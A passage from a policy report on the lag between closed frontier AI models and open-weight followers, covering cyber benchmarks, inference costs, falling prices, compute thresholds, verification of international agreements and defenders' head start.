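Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, shows how much the measured lag can depend on a developer's choice of test. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai reported that the model beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known vulnerabilities, which would mean no lag. It trailed both at developing exploits. Epoch AI later combined several security tests into a cyber index, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3 where the closed frontier stood six to seven months before October 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test about furniture assembly, so the longer lags are not limited to security.

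The newest result shows a slightly shorter lag of about five months. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the November open-weight model matched an Anthropic model from June on three new simulated networks with stronger defenses. AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held since July.

### Stronger models that outsiders cannot use

All these lags start from the date on which a closed model became available or known. A frontier developer may have had the capability for months by then. Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They also estimate a delay of 114 days between the end of training for Anthropic's Claude Mythos and the release of Fable 5, assuming that training ended in mid-February 2026. The lag between finished models is

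public lag + leader's release delay − follower's release delay

If the public lag is four months, the leader delays its release by 114 days and the follower releases its model at once, then the follower is almost eight months behind. Followers also test their models before release, so the true figure would be somewhat lower.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected organizations, to help them find and fix flaws in their software. If only public models count, the lag starts about two months later, with Fable 5 in June. Five months after the April announcement, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could also build complete exploits on its own. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but CAISI and Epoch AI also rated GLM-5.3 the strongest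 open-weight model on security.

CAISI tested Mythos Preview alongside public models, which gives a rare measurement of what a held-back model adds:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Best public model in the comparison | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit development | 21% | 41% | 57% |
| Translating programs (PortBench) | 42% | 78% | 80% |

Including the restricted model widens the gap in exploit development from about 19 points to 36. It makes almost no difference on PortBench, because GPT-5.5 was already nearly as good as the restricted model. The effect of hidden models on the true gap therefore varies by capability and is probably largest for the capabilities that lead developers to hold a model back.

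Some of the strongest models at the end of 2026 are still unreleased. AISI notes that Mythos 5 is not Anthropic's most capable model. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that models they were still testing had each found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Epoch AI's data includes an unreleased Google DeepMind system for mathematical research, but Epoch gives it no score on its capabilities index. Outsiders can't compare these systems with open-weight models on the same scale, so the true lag is longer than the published one by an unknown amount.

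### Whether the lag has followed compute

If efficiency brings followers closer, the lag should shrink when efficiency drives most of the progress and grow when leaders add compute quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, and Bogaart and colleagues report that it has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If so, this slowdown should have shortened the lag.

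The measurements disagree about whether it did:

| Measure | Earlier lag | Later lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 3 months (2023 to October 2025) | 4 months (early 2026) |
| 17 public and private benchmarks | Smallest in January 2025 | Growing since then |
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | 9.8 months (December 2024) | 3.4 months (June 2026) |
| Time to match the first strong model of a new kind (Cloutier and colleagues) | 8.5 months (reasoning) | 4.8–6 months (agents) |
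| Cyber tests (AISI) | 6–10 months (most of 2025) | 4–7 months (mid-2026) |

The widest lag in one row and the narrowest in another come from DeepSeek's V3 and R1, which were released less than a month apart. The Artificial Analysis index uses today's hard tests, on which V3 only matched Claude 3 Opus from the previous March. R1, a reasoning model, caught up with models that were only four months old. One release can change the trend this much because only 23 of the 324 open-weight models that yaroslavvb tracked beat every earlier one.

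Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, shows the danger of extrapolating from one measure. The lag on the Artificial Analysis index had been shrinking since summer 2024, and a straight line through the data reached zero on December 3, 2026. Dborin did not take the date seriously, because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed at just under five months throughout. On December 3, Raschka's figure for the best open-weight model was a lag of 93 days.

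The record therefore neither confirms nor refutes the view that efficiency speeds the spread of capabilities. Even if the gap had clearly narrowed, that could have had other causes, such as distillation and DeepSeek's decision to publish its methods.

It is also a poor guide to a power cap, because compute grew quickly throughout. Fast growth does not only help leaders. Take a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute whose own hardware grows 2.5-fold a year while algorithmic efficiency grows 3-fold. By the earlier formula, it reaches the leader's present level in

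ln 10 / ln (2.5 × 3) ≈ 1.1 years

If a cap held the follower's hardware growth to the 1.4-fold gain from better chips, the wait would be 1.6 years. Some of the recent short lags may therefore depend on followers' own hardware growth. A worldwide cap could stop that growth, but a limit on the largest sites would not. The data include no period like either case. We also can't tell from them whether scarce power would lead developers at the frontier to keep more of their models private. If it did, the lag behind publicly known models would look shorter while the lag behind the best models grew.

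### Who trains the open-weight models

A short lag shows that some developer behind the frontier can train a nearly current model, but not that a small developer can. Z.ai was worth $7 billion when it listed its shares in January 2026 and about $65 billion by July, according to CAISI, although its 2025 revenue was only $105 million. Alibaba, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Amazon have also released notable open-weight models.

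Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. At 40% utilization, the follower with 1,000 H100s would need about five and a half months for the same run, and renting the chips at the March 2026 price would cost about $9.5 million, excluding failed experiments, data and staff. A small developer also could not simply repeat a published run. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases, and none included the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

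Money alone doesn't produce a short lag. Amazon is far richer than Moonshot, but on December 3 its Ergo model was 84 days further behind the frontier than Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The known exceptions to private funding still needed large computers. Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and code. For most universities, startups and individuals, the lag is how long they wait for someone else to release a model they can download.

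## What it takes to run a capable model

Anyone can download Kimi K3, but few people have a computer that can run it. Even its developer, Moonshot AI, had too little hardware at first. It paused new subscriptions, as mentioned earlier, after two days of requests nearly filled its computing clusters, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (Jul. 20)* (2026). TechNode (2026) reports that the company reserved all its capacity for existing subscribers. Whether someone who has a model's weights can use them depends mostly on memory, electricity and the number of users who share the hardware.

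### What determines the cost

A computer has to keep all of a model's weights in fast memory close to its processors. The space they need, in bytes, is

memory = total parameters × bits per parameter / 8

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and stores most of them at 4 bits each. Storing all of them at 4 bits would take 1.4 terabytes, but some use higher precision, and the cloud company Hyperstack measured the download at 1.561 terabytes. At 16 bits each, they would take 5.6 terabytes. Rounding parameters to fewer bits can make a model worse, and K3 already uses so few that users probably cannot shrink it much further.

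For each token, a model performs roughly two operations per parameter it uses. K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token, so it does about as much arithmetic as a dense model of that size but needs 27 times the memory. Sparse designs greatly reduced the compute Chinese developers needed for training, but made their models harder for individuals to run.

Long texts take extra memory because the key-value cache described earlier grows with every token. Suppose a model with 30 billion parameters has 64 layers, each storing 2,048 numbers per token at two bytes each. Every token takes about 0.26 megabytes, and a million tokens take 262 gigabytes, far more than the model itself. Most of K3's layers keep a fixed-size summary instead. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), by the developers of vLLM, widely used software for running models, reports that one layer's summary takes about as much space as storing a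 few thousand tokens. The design therefore saves memory only on texts longer than that, such as the records of agents that work through hundreds of thousands of tokens.

Models also write more when they reason or work as agents. Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a summary of a conference talk, gives a range of 20 to 100 turns for an agent's task. At the 118 tokens per second that vLLM measured, K3 would need about seven minutes to write 50 turns of 1,000 tokens each, compared with about four seconds for a direct answer of 500 tokens.

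### A cluster and a gaming computer

K3 barely fits on a server with eight Nvidia B300s, the company's newest widely sold chips, and it needs at least 16 of the earlier B200s. AMD found that eight of its MI355X chips can hold the weights. Hyperstack ran K3 on 32 older H100s, although H100s are not on vLLM's list of recommended hardware. Each of these chips has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill 20 of them. The model was ready to answer questions eleven minutes after the software started.

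A 30-billion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per parameter takes 15 gigabytes, so it fits on Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card with 32 gigabytes of memory, with room left for about 65,000 tokens of text in the example above. The assumptions in the table are a total of 1,500 watts for each H100, as before, 800 watts for the gaming computer, and an electricity price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

| | Kimi K3 | 30-billion-parameter model |
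|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1,561 GB | 15 GB |
| Hardware | 32 H100s | One RTX 5090 |
| Cost of hardware | $64 an hour to rent | Under $2,500 to buy the card |
| Power | 48 kW | 0.8 kW |
| Electricity for a full day | $115 | $1.92 |

Renting the K3 cluster all year would cost about $560,000, more than most individuals and many university groups can afford, but renting it for four hours costs only $256. The cluster draws about a thousandth of the 50 megawatts at which New York's pause on new data centers begins, so a cap on large sites would not stop anyone from running K3, though it could raise the rental price.

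### Why sharing makes a model cheaper

A private copy of K3 is expensive to run for one person. vLLM measured K3 at 118 tokens per second for a single user on 16 GB300s, which are much faster than H100s. Even if Hyperstack's cluster matched that speed, it would generate only about 425,000 tokens an hour, at a cost of $150 per million tokens, compared with the $15 per million that Moonshot charges.

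Speculative decoding narrows the difference. A small model drafts several tokens, and K3 checks them in one step, which is faster than writing them one at a time. On average, K3 accepted 4.7 tokens per step in coding and 2.6 in creative writing. Speculative decoding raised the speed for one user to 370 tokens per second, which would cut the private cluster's cost to $48 per million tokens, still three times Moonshot's price.

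The rest of the difference comes from sharing chips among many users. When a chip generates text for one user, it spends much of its time fetching weights from memory, and it could use the same weights for many other users' tokens in almost the same time. Sparse models need especially many users. K3 sends each token to 16 of its 896 experts, so each expert gets an average of one token for every 56 processed together. An average of 100 tokens per expert therefore requires about 5,600 simultaneous requests.

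Moonshot recommends running K3 on 64 or more chips with fast connections between them, according to Hyperstack. Such a system can serve many people cheaply, but data traffic between the chips can slow each person's answer. An operator can arrange the chips so that answers arrive faster, but then the system serves fewer people at once.

Most people who use K3 will therefore use a copy run by a hosting company. These companies have a lot of capacity. Cloutier and colleagues report that one of them, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. A cap on total data center power would limit these hosts as well as the developers.

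### How fast the price of a capability falls

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That cost has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. A summary of the work, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), gives the example of a 75% score on the science test GPQA Diamond. OpenAI's o3 reached that score in January 2025 for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched it for 0.04 cents a question.

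Other estimates are much lower:

| Estimate | What it measures | Annual fall in price |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman | Cheapest way to reach a fixed benchmark score, since 2023 | 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | The same, on three benchmarks, April 2024 to November 2025 | 5- to 10-fold |
| *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* | List price per token at constant quality, giving more weight to popular models | 3.4-fold |
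| Zhu | List price per token at constant capability, across models on sale, January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold |

The lowest figure comes from *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), which estimates how prices changed across the market, not just for the cheapest model at each capability level. Its main estimate is that prices fell 40% a year, though other ways of handling errors in the capability scores give 29–59%. Half of the total decline came in February and September 2025, when new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 mini entered the data. Prices did not fall between January and July 2026.

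The list price per token can also mislead if newer models use more tokens for the same job. Zhu could not establish that the price of a completed task had fallen, but had token counts for only 14 of the 87 models on Roodman's list of the cheapest options, so the result is not evidence against the 13-fold figure.

The lowest price of a capability matters more for proliferation than the market average, because an actor can choose the cheapest model that has it. Prices also fall fastest for new capabilities. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of reaching a given score falls 75-fold a year at first, slowing to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Gundlach and colleagues find that prices fall 31-fold a year for the highest range of GPQA scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest.

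But a lower price does not always mean that a model takes less computation to run. Part of the early drop probably comes from competition, since the first company to offer a capability can charge extra for it. Someone running a private copy benefits only from better models and hardware. For them, the 3-fold annual gain that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to algorithms, plus any fall in chip prices, is a better guide to how quickly costs fall.

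Many of the savings also come from frontier developers. GPT-5.6 Luna is cheap to use, but it is a closed model, so OpenAI still controls it. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, argues that open models threaten these companies less than they seem to, because frontier models are also getting cheaper at any given level of performance. In November 2025, however, Gundlach and colleagues found that many of the best low- and medium-priced options on GPQA were open-weight models, while closed models dominated at the highest scores.

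### From the frontier to a gaming card

In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that a single RTX 5090 could run models that matched the best in the world from 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the lag might be longer in real use, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks.

If the same delay still held, by mid-2027 a gaming card could run a model as good as Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. That may be too optimistic. K3 would have to shrink almost 50-fold to fit in the card's memory, so the owner has to wait for someone to build a much smaller model with similar abilities. Distillation helps, but small models trained this way copy a large model's reasoning better than its knowledge. Long agent tasks are also an obstacle because of the memory they need.

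Better consumer hardware is also unlikely to arrive soon. Wccftech's *AI Has Taken Over the Consumer GPU Market* (2026) reported in February that Nvidia and AMD planned no new gaming cards for 2026 and that Nvidia had delayed its next generation beyond 2027. Until then, most of the improvement will have to come from the models. Sparse designs can help if the whole model fits in memory. K2-Horizon, for example, would take about 18 gigabytes at 4 bits and uses only 4 billion of its 36 billion parameters per token, so it should run quickly on one card.

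### One copy or thousands

Some uses need very little hardware. A person who wants instructions, or help with a single program, needs only one copy of the model and can often wait for the answer. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the updates. Each attack cost roughly $1,000, about the price of renting the K3 cluster for 16 hours.

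Other uses keep improving with more computing power. Gundlach and colleagues found that about half of the measured progress on GPQA went along with higher spending per answer. A large developer can also run many copies of a model at once and keep the best result. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

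| Chance of success per attempt | With 10 attempts | With 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 9.6% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 63% |

The advantage of scale is therefore greatest on tasks that the model can barely do. It also depends on having an easy way to recognize success, such as checking a proof by computer or seeing whether an attack works. Without one, somebody has to read 1,000 answers, and the attempts may all share the same mistake.

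An actor with only one machine can sometimes compensate by waiting. If each attempt takes an hour, a machine that runs one at a time needs about six weeks for a thousand attempts. That may be acceptable to a mathematician working on an old problem, but it would be too slow for an attacker trying to exploit a flaw before an update fixes it, or for a trading firm competing with faster rivals.

Scale matters even more when the work consists of many tasks, such as serving millions of customers, searching all of a country's software for flaws or running a large automated research program. The 150-megawatt developer from the earlier examples has 100,000 H100s, enough for 3,125 copies of Hyperstack's cluster, while the follower's 1,000 H100s are enough for 31. If inference becomes ten times as efficient, both can run ten times as many agents, and the leader still runs about 100 times as many as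 the follower. The number of agents also depends on the model. Stewart (2026), in Epoch AI's October newsletter, cites an estimate that nearly 2 billion agents could soon exist, but this is an upper bound that assumes they run on cheap models.

The latest hardware especially improves the efficiency of running agents, which favors those who can afford to keep replacing their chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing capacity could therefore support about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier. However, according to Epoch AI's June 2026 newsletter, Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla found signs that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply.

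A power cap would make that shortage worse and limit how many agents even the largest developer could run. It would have little effect on uses that need only one copy of a model, especially if it fits on a gaming computer that draws 800 watts.

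## What faster spread would change for safety policy

An attacker who wants to break into people's browsers needs only one copy of a capable model. How well society can prepare for such attacks therefore depends on how long the ability stays with the developer that first produced it. Heim and Pilz call this time the critical period. During it, the developer can test the new ability and warn governments, and defenders can use the developer's model to look for weaknesses before attackers have anything comparable. If efficiency gains shortened the critical period, developers, governments and defenders would all have less time to prepare.

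### The lag as time for defense

Computer security is the clearest case so far. When Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it was concerned that the model could make large-scale attacks more likely that year, Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* page lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the first partners in a defensive program built around the model. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

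Fasano and colleagues report that the participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. The count doesn't show how many of the bugs an attacker could have used, but early access clearly sped up the repairs.

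Open-weight models caught up quickly. Ho (2026) judged in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* that Mythos Preview's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend. Yet Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3, which has a similar ability, less than five months after Anthropic's announcement. Kimi K3.1 Pro followed in November and matched Anthropic's June model, Mythos 5, in AISI's tests, though neither model completed the hardest simulated network. By late 2026, anyone who can rent a cluster can use abilities much like those Anthropic withheld in April.

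The Chinese developers took some precautions. Axios reported that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners worked with the model. Moonshot reduced K3.1 Pro's offensive abilities before publishing it, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), although AISI's result suggests that the model kept a good deal of them. OpenAI and Anthropic require organizations to register before using their most capable models for security work, according to the newsletter article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. They can keep this requirement for as long as they like because they haven't released the weights.

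Finding a flaw protects nobody until users install the fix:

time to spare = lag − time to find and fix the flaw − time to install the update

Suppose finding and fixing a flaw takes one month and the lag is five months. Someone whose browser updates within a month has three months to spare, but a hospital that takes six months to update its systems is exposed for two. If the lag shrank to three months, the browser user would have one month to spare and the hospital would be exposed for four.

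Attackers can also use a published fix to find the flaw it repairs. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) calls the time between publishing a fix and delivering it to users the patch gap. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox, described earlier, exploited this gap in six releases, and a user only had to load a web page for the attacker to read files on their computer. Mozilla had already found and fixed all of these flaws, but its users were still vulnerable because the fixes had not reached them. Faster updates would therefore help even if the lag before capabilities spread stayed the same.

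How much harm the head start prevented is disputed. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in early autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview's weights had leaked in April. Lambert accepted that there would have been more attacks, but noted that little seemed to have changed in the month after GLM-5.3's release. That was before "Black October", a wave of critical flaws in widely used software. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely keeps to the earlier view but admits to being nervous about it. The calm after GLM-5.3 is weak evidence about what an April leak would have done, because defenders had already spent almost five months fixing software with Mythos Preview. The October wave is also ambiguous evidence, since defenders may have found many of the flaws themselves.

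A power cap could make a head start less useful to defenders, who have to search a huge amount of software, while an attacker needs only one flaw. Mythos Preview costs $125 per million output tokens, so Anthropic's $100 million buys at most 800 billion of them. If scarce electricity doubled the price, the same money would buy half as much searching. One of the Firefox attacks would cost about $2,000 instead of about $1,000, which would deter few attackers.

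### How long a compute threshold lasts

Governments also use training compute to decide which models need scrutiny. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Compute is a convenient measure because a developer knows roughly how much a training run will use before it starts. But as algorithms improve, a developer can reach the same capability with less compute.

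Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model that the 150-megawatt developer trained with 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If algorithmic efficiency grows g-fold a year, a fixed threshold of T keeps covering new models with that capability for

ln(3.5 × 10²⁶ / T) / ln g

years. With T at 10²⁵ FLOP, that is 3.2 years at 3-fold annual gains and 1.5 years at 10-fold. The table gives the compute needed to train such a model and the number of H100s that could do it in 100 days:

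| Years after first appearance | At 3-fold a year | At 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (100,000 H100s) | 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (100,000 H100s) |
| 1 | 1.2 × 10²⁶ (33,000) | 3.5 × 10²⁵ (10,000) |
| 2 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ (11,000) | 3.5 × 10²⁴ (1,000) |
| 3 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ (3,700) | 3.5 × 10²³ (100) |
| 5 | 1.4 × 10²⁴ (410) | 3.5 × 10²¹ (1) |

The last row's extrapolation to a single chip probably goes too far, since very small training runs seem to gain less from new methods. A power cap could either speed up or slow algorithmic gains. The threshold would last 2.0 years if gains rose to 6-fold a year, and more than ten years if they fell to 1.4-fold.

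Some capable models are already close to the European threshold. By the earlier estimate, training DeepSeek V4-Pro took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP before reinforcement learning, just under the threshold. The model trailed the frontier by only five months on AISI's narrow cyber tasks.

A rule that counted only pre-training compute would miss post-training and any gains from spending more compute on each answer. For example, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, so the rule would treat the two as identical.

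### Lowering the threshold or restricting research

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett proposes an agreement that would ban training above a threshold, restrict research that undermines the threshold, and lower it as methods improve. People could keep using existing models. The plan focuses on training because a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Once a dangerous model exists, its developer also can't prove to other countries that every copy is gone.

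Barnett considers algorithmic progress and the release of a dangerous model almost impossible to reverse. Nobody knows where the point of no return is, so the paper recommends tracking chips and developing monitoring methods now, before governments decide whether to use them.

Lowering the threshold would affect more and more harmless projects. After five years of 3-fold annual gains, the limit would have to cover clusters as small as about 410 H100s. It would then also cover South Korea's national model, A.X K2, which was planned for 512 newer and faster chips. With 10-fold annual gains, inspectors would eventually have to watch individual machines.

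Checking compliance gets harder too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how countries could verify compliance if they strongly wanted an agreement but expected some governments to cheat. Inspectors would first locate the AI chips by visiting data centers or by requiring chips that report their position. Each large site would then record what its chips had done, and inspectors would re-run part of the work to check the record. The site would have to show that too few unexplained chip-hours remained for a prohibited training run.

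A site with 100,000 H100s has to account for about 97% of its chip time to rule out a hidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP over 100 days. If the threshold fell to 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the site would have to account for 99.6%.

Scher and Thiergart see particular promise in limiting the flow of data between groups of chips. A group of 128, for example, could have fast internal links but an outside connection only fast enough to answer users' requests, which would stop many groups from training one model together. Efficiency gains would weaken this method too. On the table's assumptions, a single group of 128 H100s could train the dangerous model after about six years with 3-fold annual gains, or just under three years with 10-fold gains. Most verification methods also need years of development, although physical inspections could partly replace them.

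Restricting efficiency research would address the cause of the erosion. Barnett suggests tracking leading researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work. Relatively few people can advance the frontier, so a secret program might struggle to recruit them unnoticed. But researchers could move to a country outside the agreement, and governments might refuse to open military laboratories to inspectors. If AI systems could do the research themselves, interviewing people would achieve much less.

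Small experiments would be especially hard to police, and they would have been enough for about half the innovations in Barnett's earlier catalogue. A broad ban would also block methods that save energy or let hospitals and universities run models cheaply. Barnett wants to restrict only research that increases general-purpose capabilities, but the same training method can often serve those uses as well. Most progress under a power cap comes from better algorithms, so also banning algorithm research would come close to halting AI development.

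### A later first appearance and a shorter lag

A power cap can delay the first appearance of a dangerous capability and also shorten the time until others have it. The date of wide access depends on the sum:

time until wide access = time until first appearance + lag

In the first section's example, algorithmic efficiency grows 3-fold a year, and without a cap the lag is 4.4 years (2.0 years for the leader, 6.4 for the follower). The timeline under a cap depends on how the rate of algorithmic gains changes:

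| Algorithmic gains under the cap | First appearance | Lag | Wide access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall to 2.5-fold a year | Year 3.6 | 3.7 years | Year 7.3 |
| Rise to 4.5-fold a year | Year 2.5 | 2.5 years | Year 5.0 |

In both rows, the capability appears later than it would without the cap, and the lag is shorter. But wide access comes about 11 months later in the top row and 17 months sooner in the bottom row. These dates apply to followers that train their own models. Everyone else gets access as soon as any developer releases the weights of a capable enough model. In computer security, that has recently taken months.

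Even when the cap delays wide access, defenders may not be better off. Before a capability appears, governments can hire experts, improve their tests and get software makers to deliver updates faster. But Mozilla could not use Mythos Preview to find bugs until Anthropic had built it. Where a stronger model is a good defensive tool, a year of lag between the first such model and wide access may help defenders more than an extra year before the first model appears, so the outcome in the top row is not clearly better than having no cap.

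Heim and Pilz warn, however, that biology may favor attackers so heavily that even a superior model offers little protection. In that case, delaying wide access matters more than lengthening the lag. They advise governments to prepare ways of slowing the spread early, including tighter control over access to compute.

The lag also doesn't help people who don't know the capability exists. If a leader short of electricity kept its best model internal and told nobody what it could do, the public would first learn of the capability when a follower released a model that had it. Heim and Pilz therefore want governments to set up ways for leading developers to share information about unreleased capabilities. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of some closed models also leaves a gap in oversight, because it reportedly did not cover open models as of August (The Next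 Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*).

### The case for wider access

A longer lag also means that a few companies hold a powerful capability alone for longer. Anthropic chose who could join Project Glasswing, and OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a similar arrangement, in which the company offers defenders it trusts a model for finding and fixing flaws. A small hospital or volunteer software project outside these programs has to wait. People who worry more about concentrated power than about misuse could reasonably prefer the shorter lag in the bottom row of the timeline.

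Barnett recommends limiting small buyers' direct chip purchases and encouraging them to rent computing power through the cloud, because a few large data centers are easier to monitor. Small users would keep their access, but a government or cloud company could cut it off.

Once a model's weights are openly released, nobody can withdraw access to them. AISI warns about the risks of releasing weights but also lists benefits: users can keep their data on their own machines and rely on a model that no provider can change, and some safety research requires the weights. Lambert thinks open models help keep attack and defense in balance.

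Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. According to The Next Web, the risk researcher Henry Papadatos calls that overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. His objection is weaker for a browser maker that can ship a fix within days. But a free model that finds a flaw in a hospital's outdated software is of little use until somebody installs the update.
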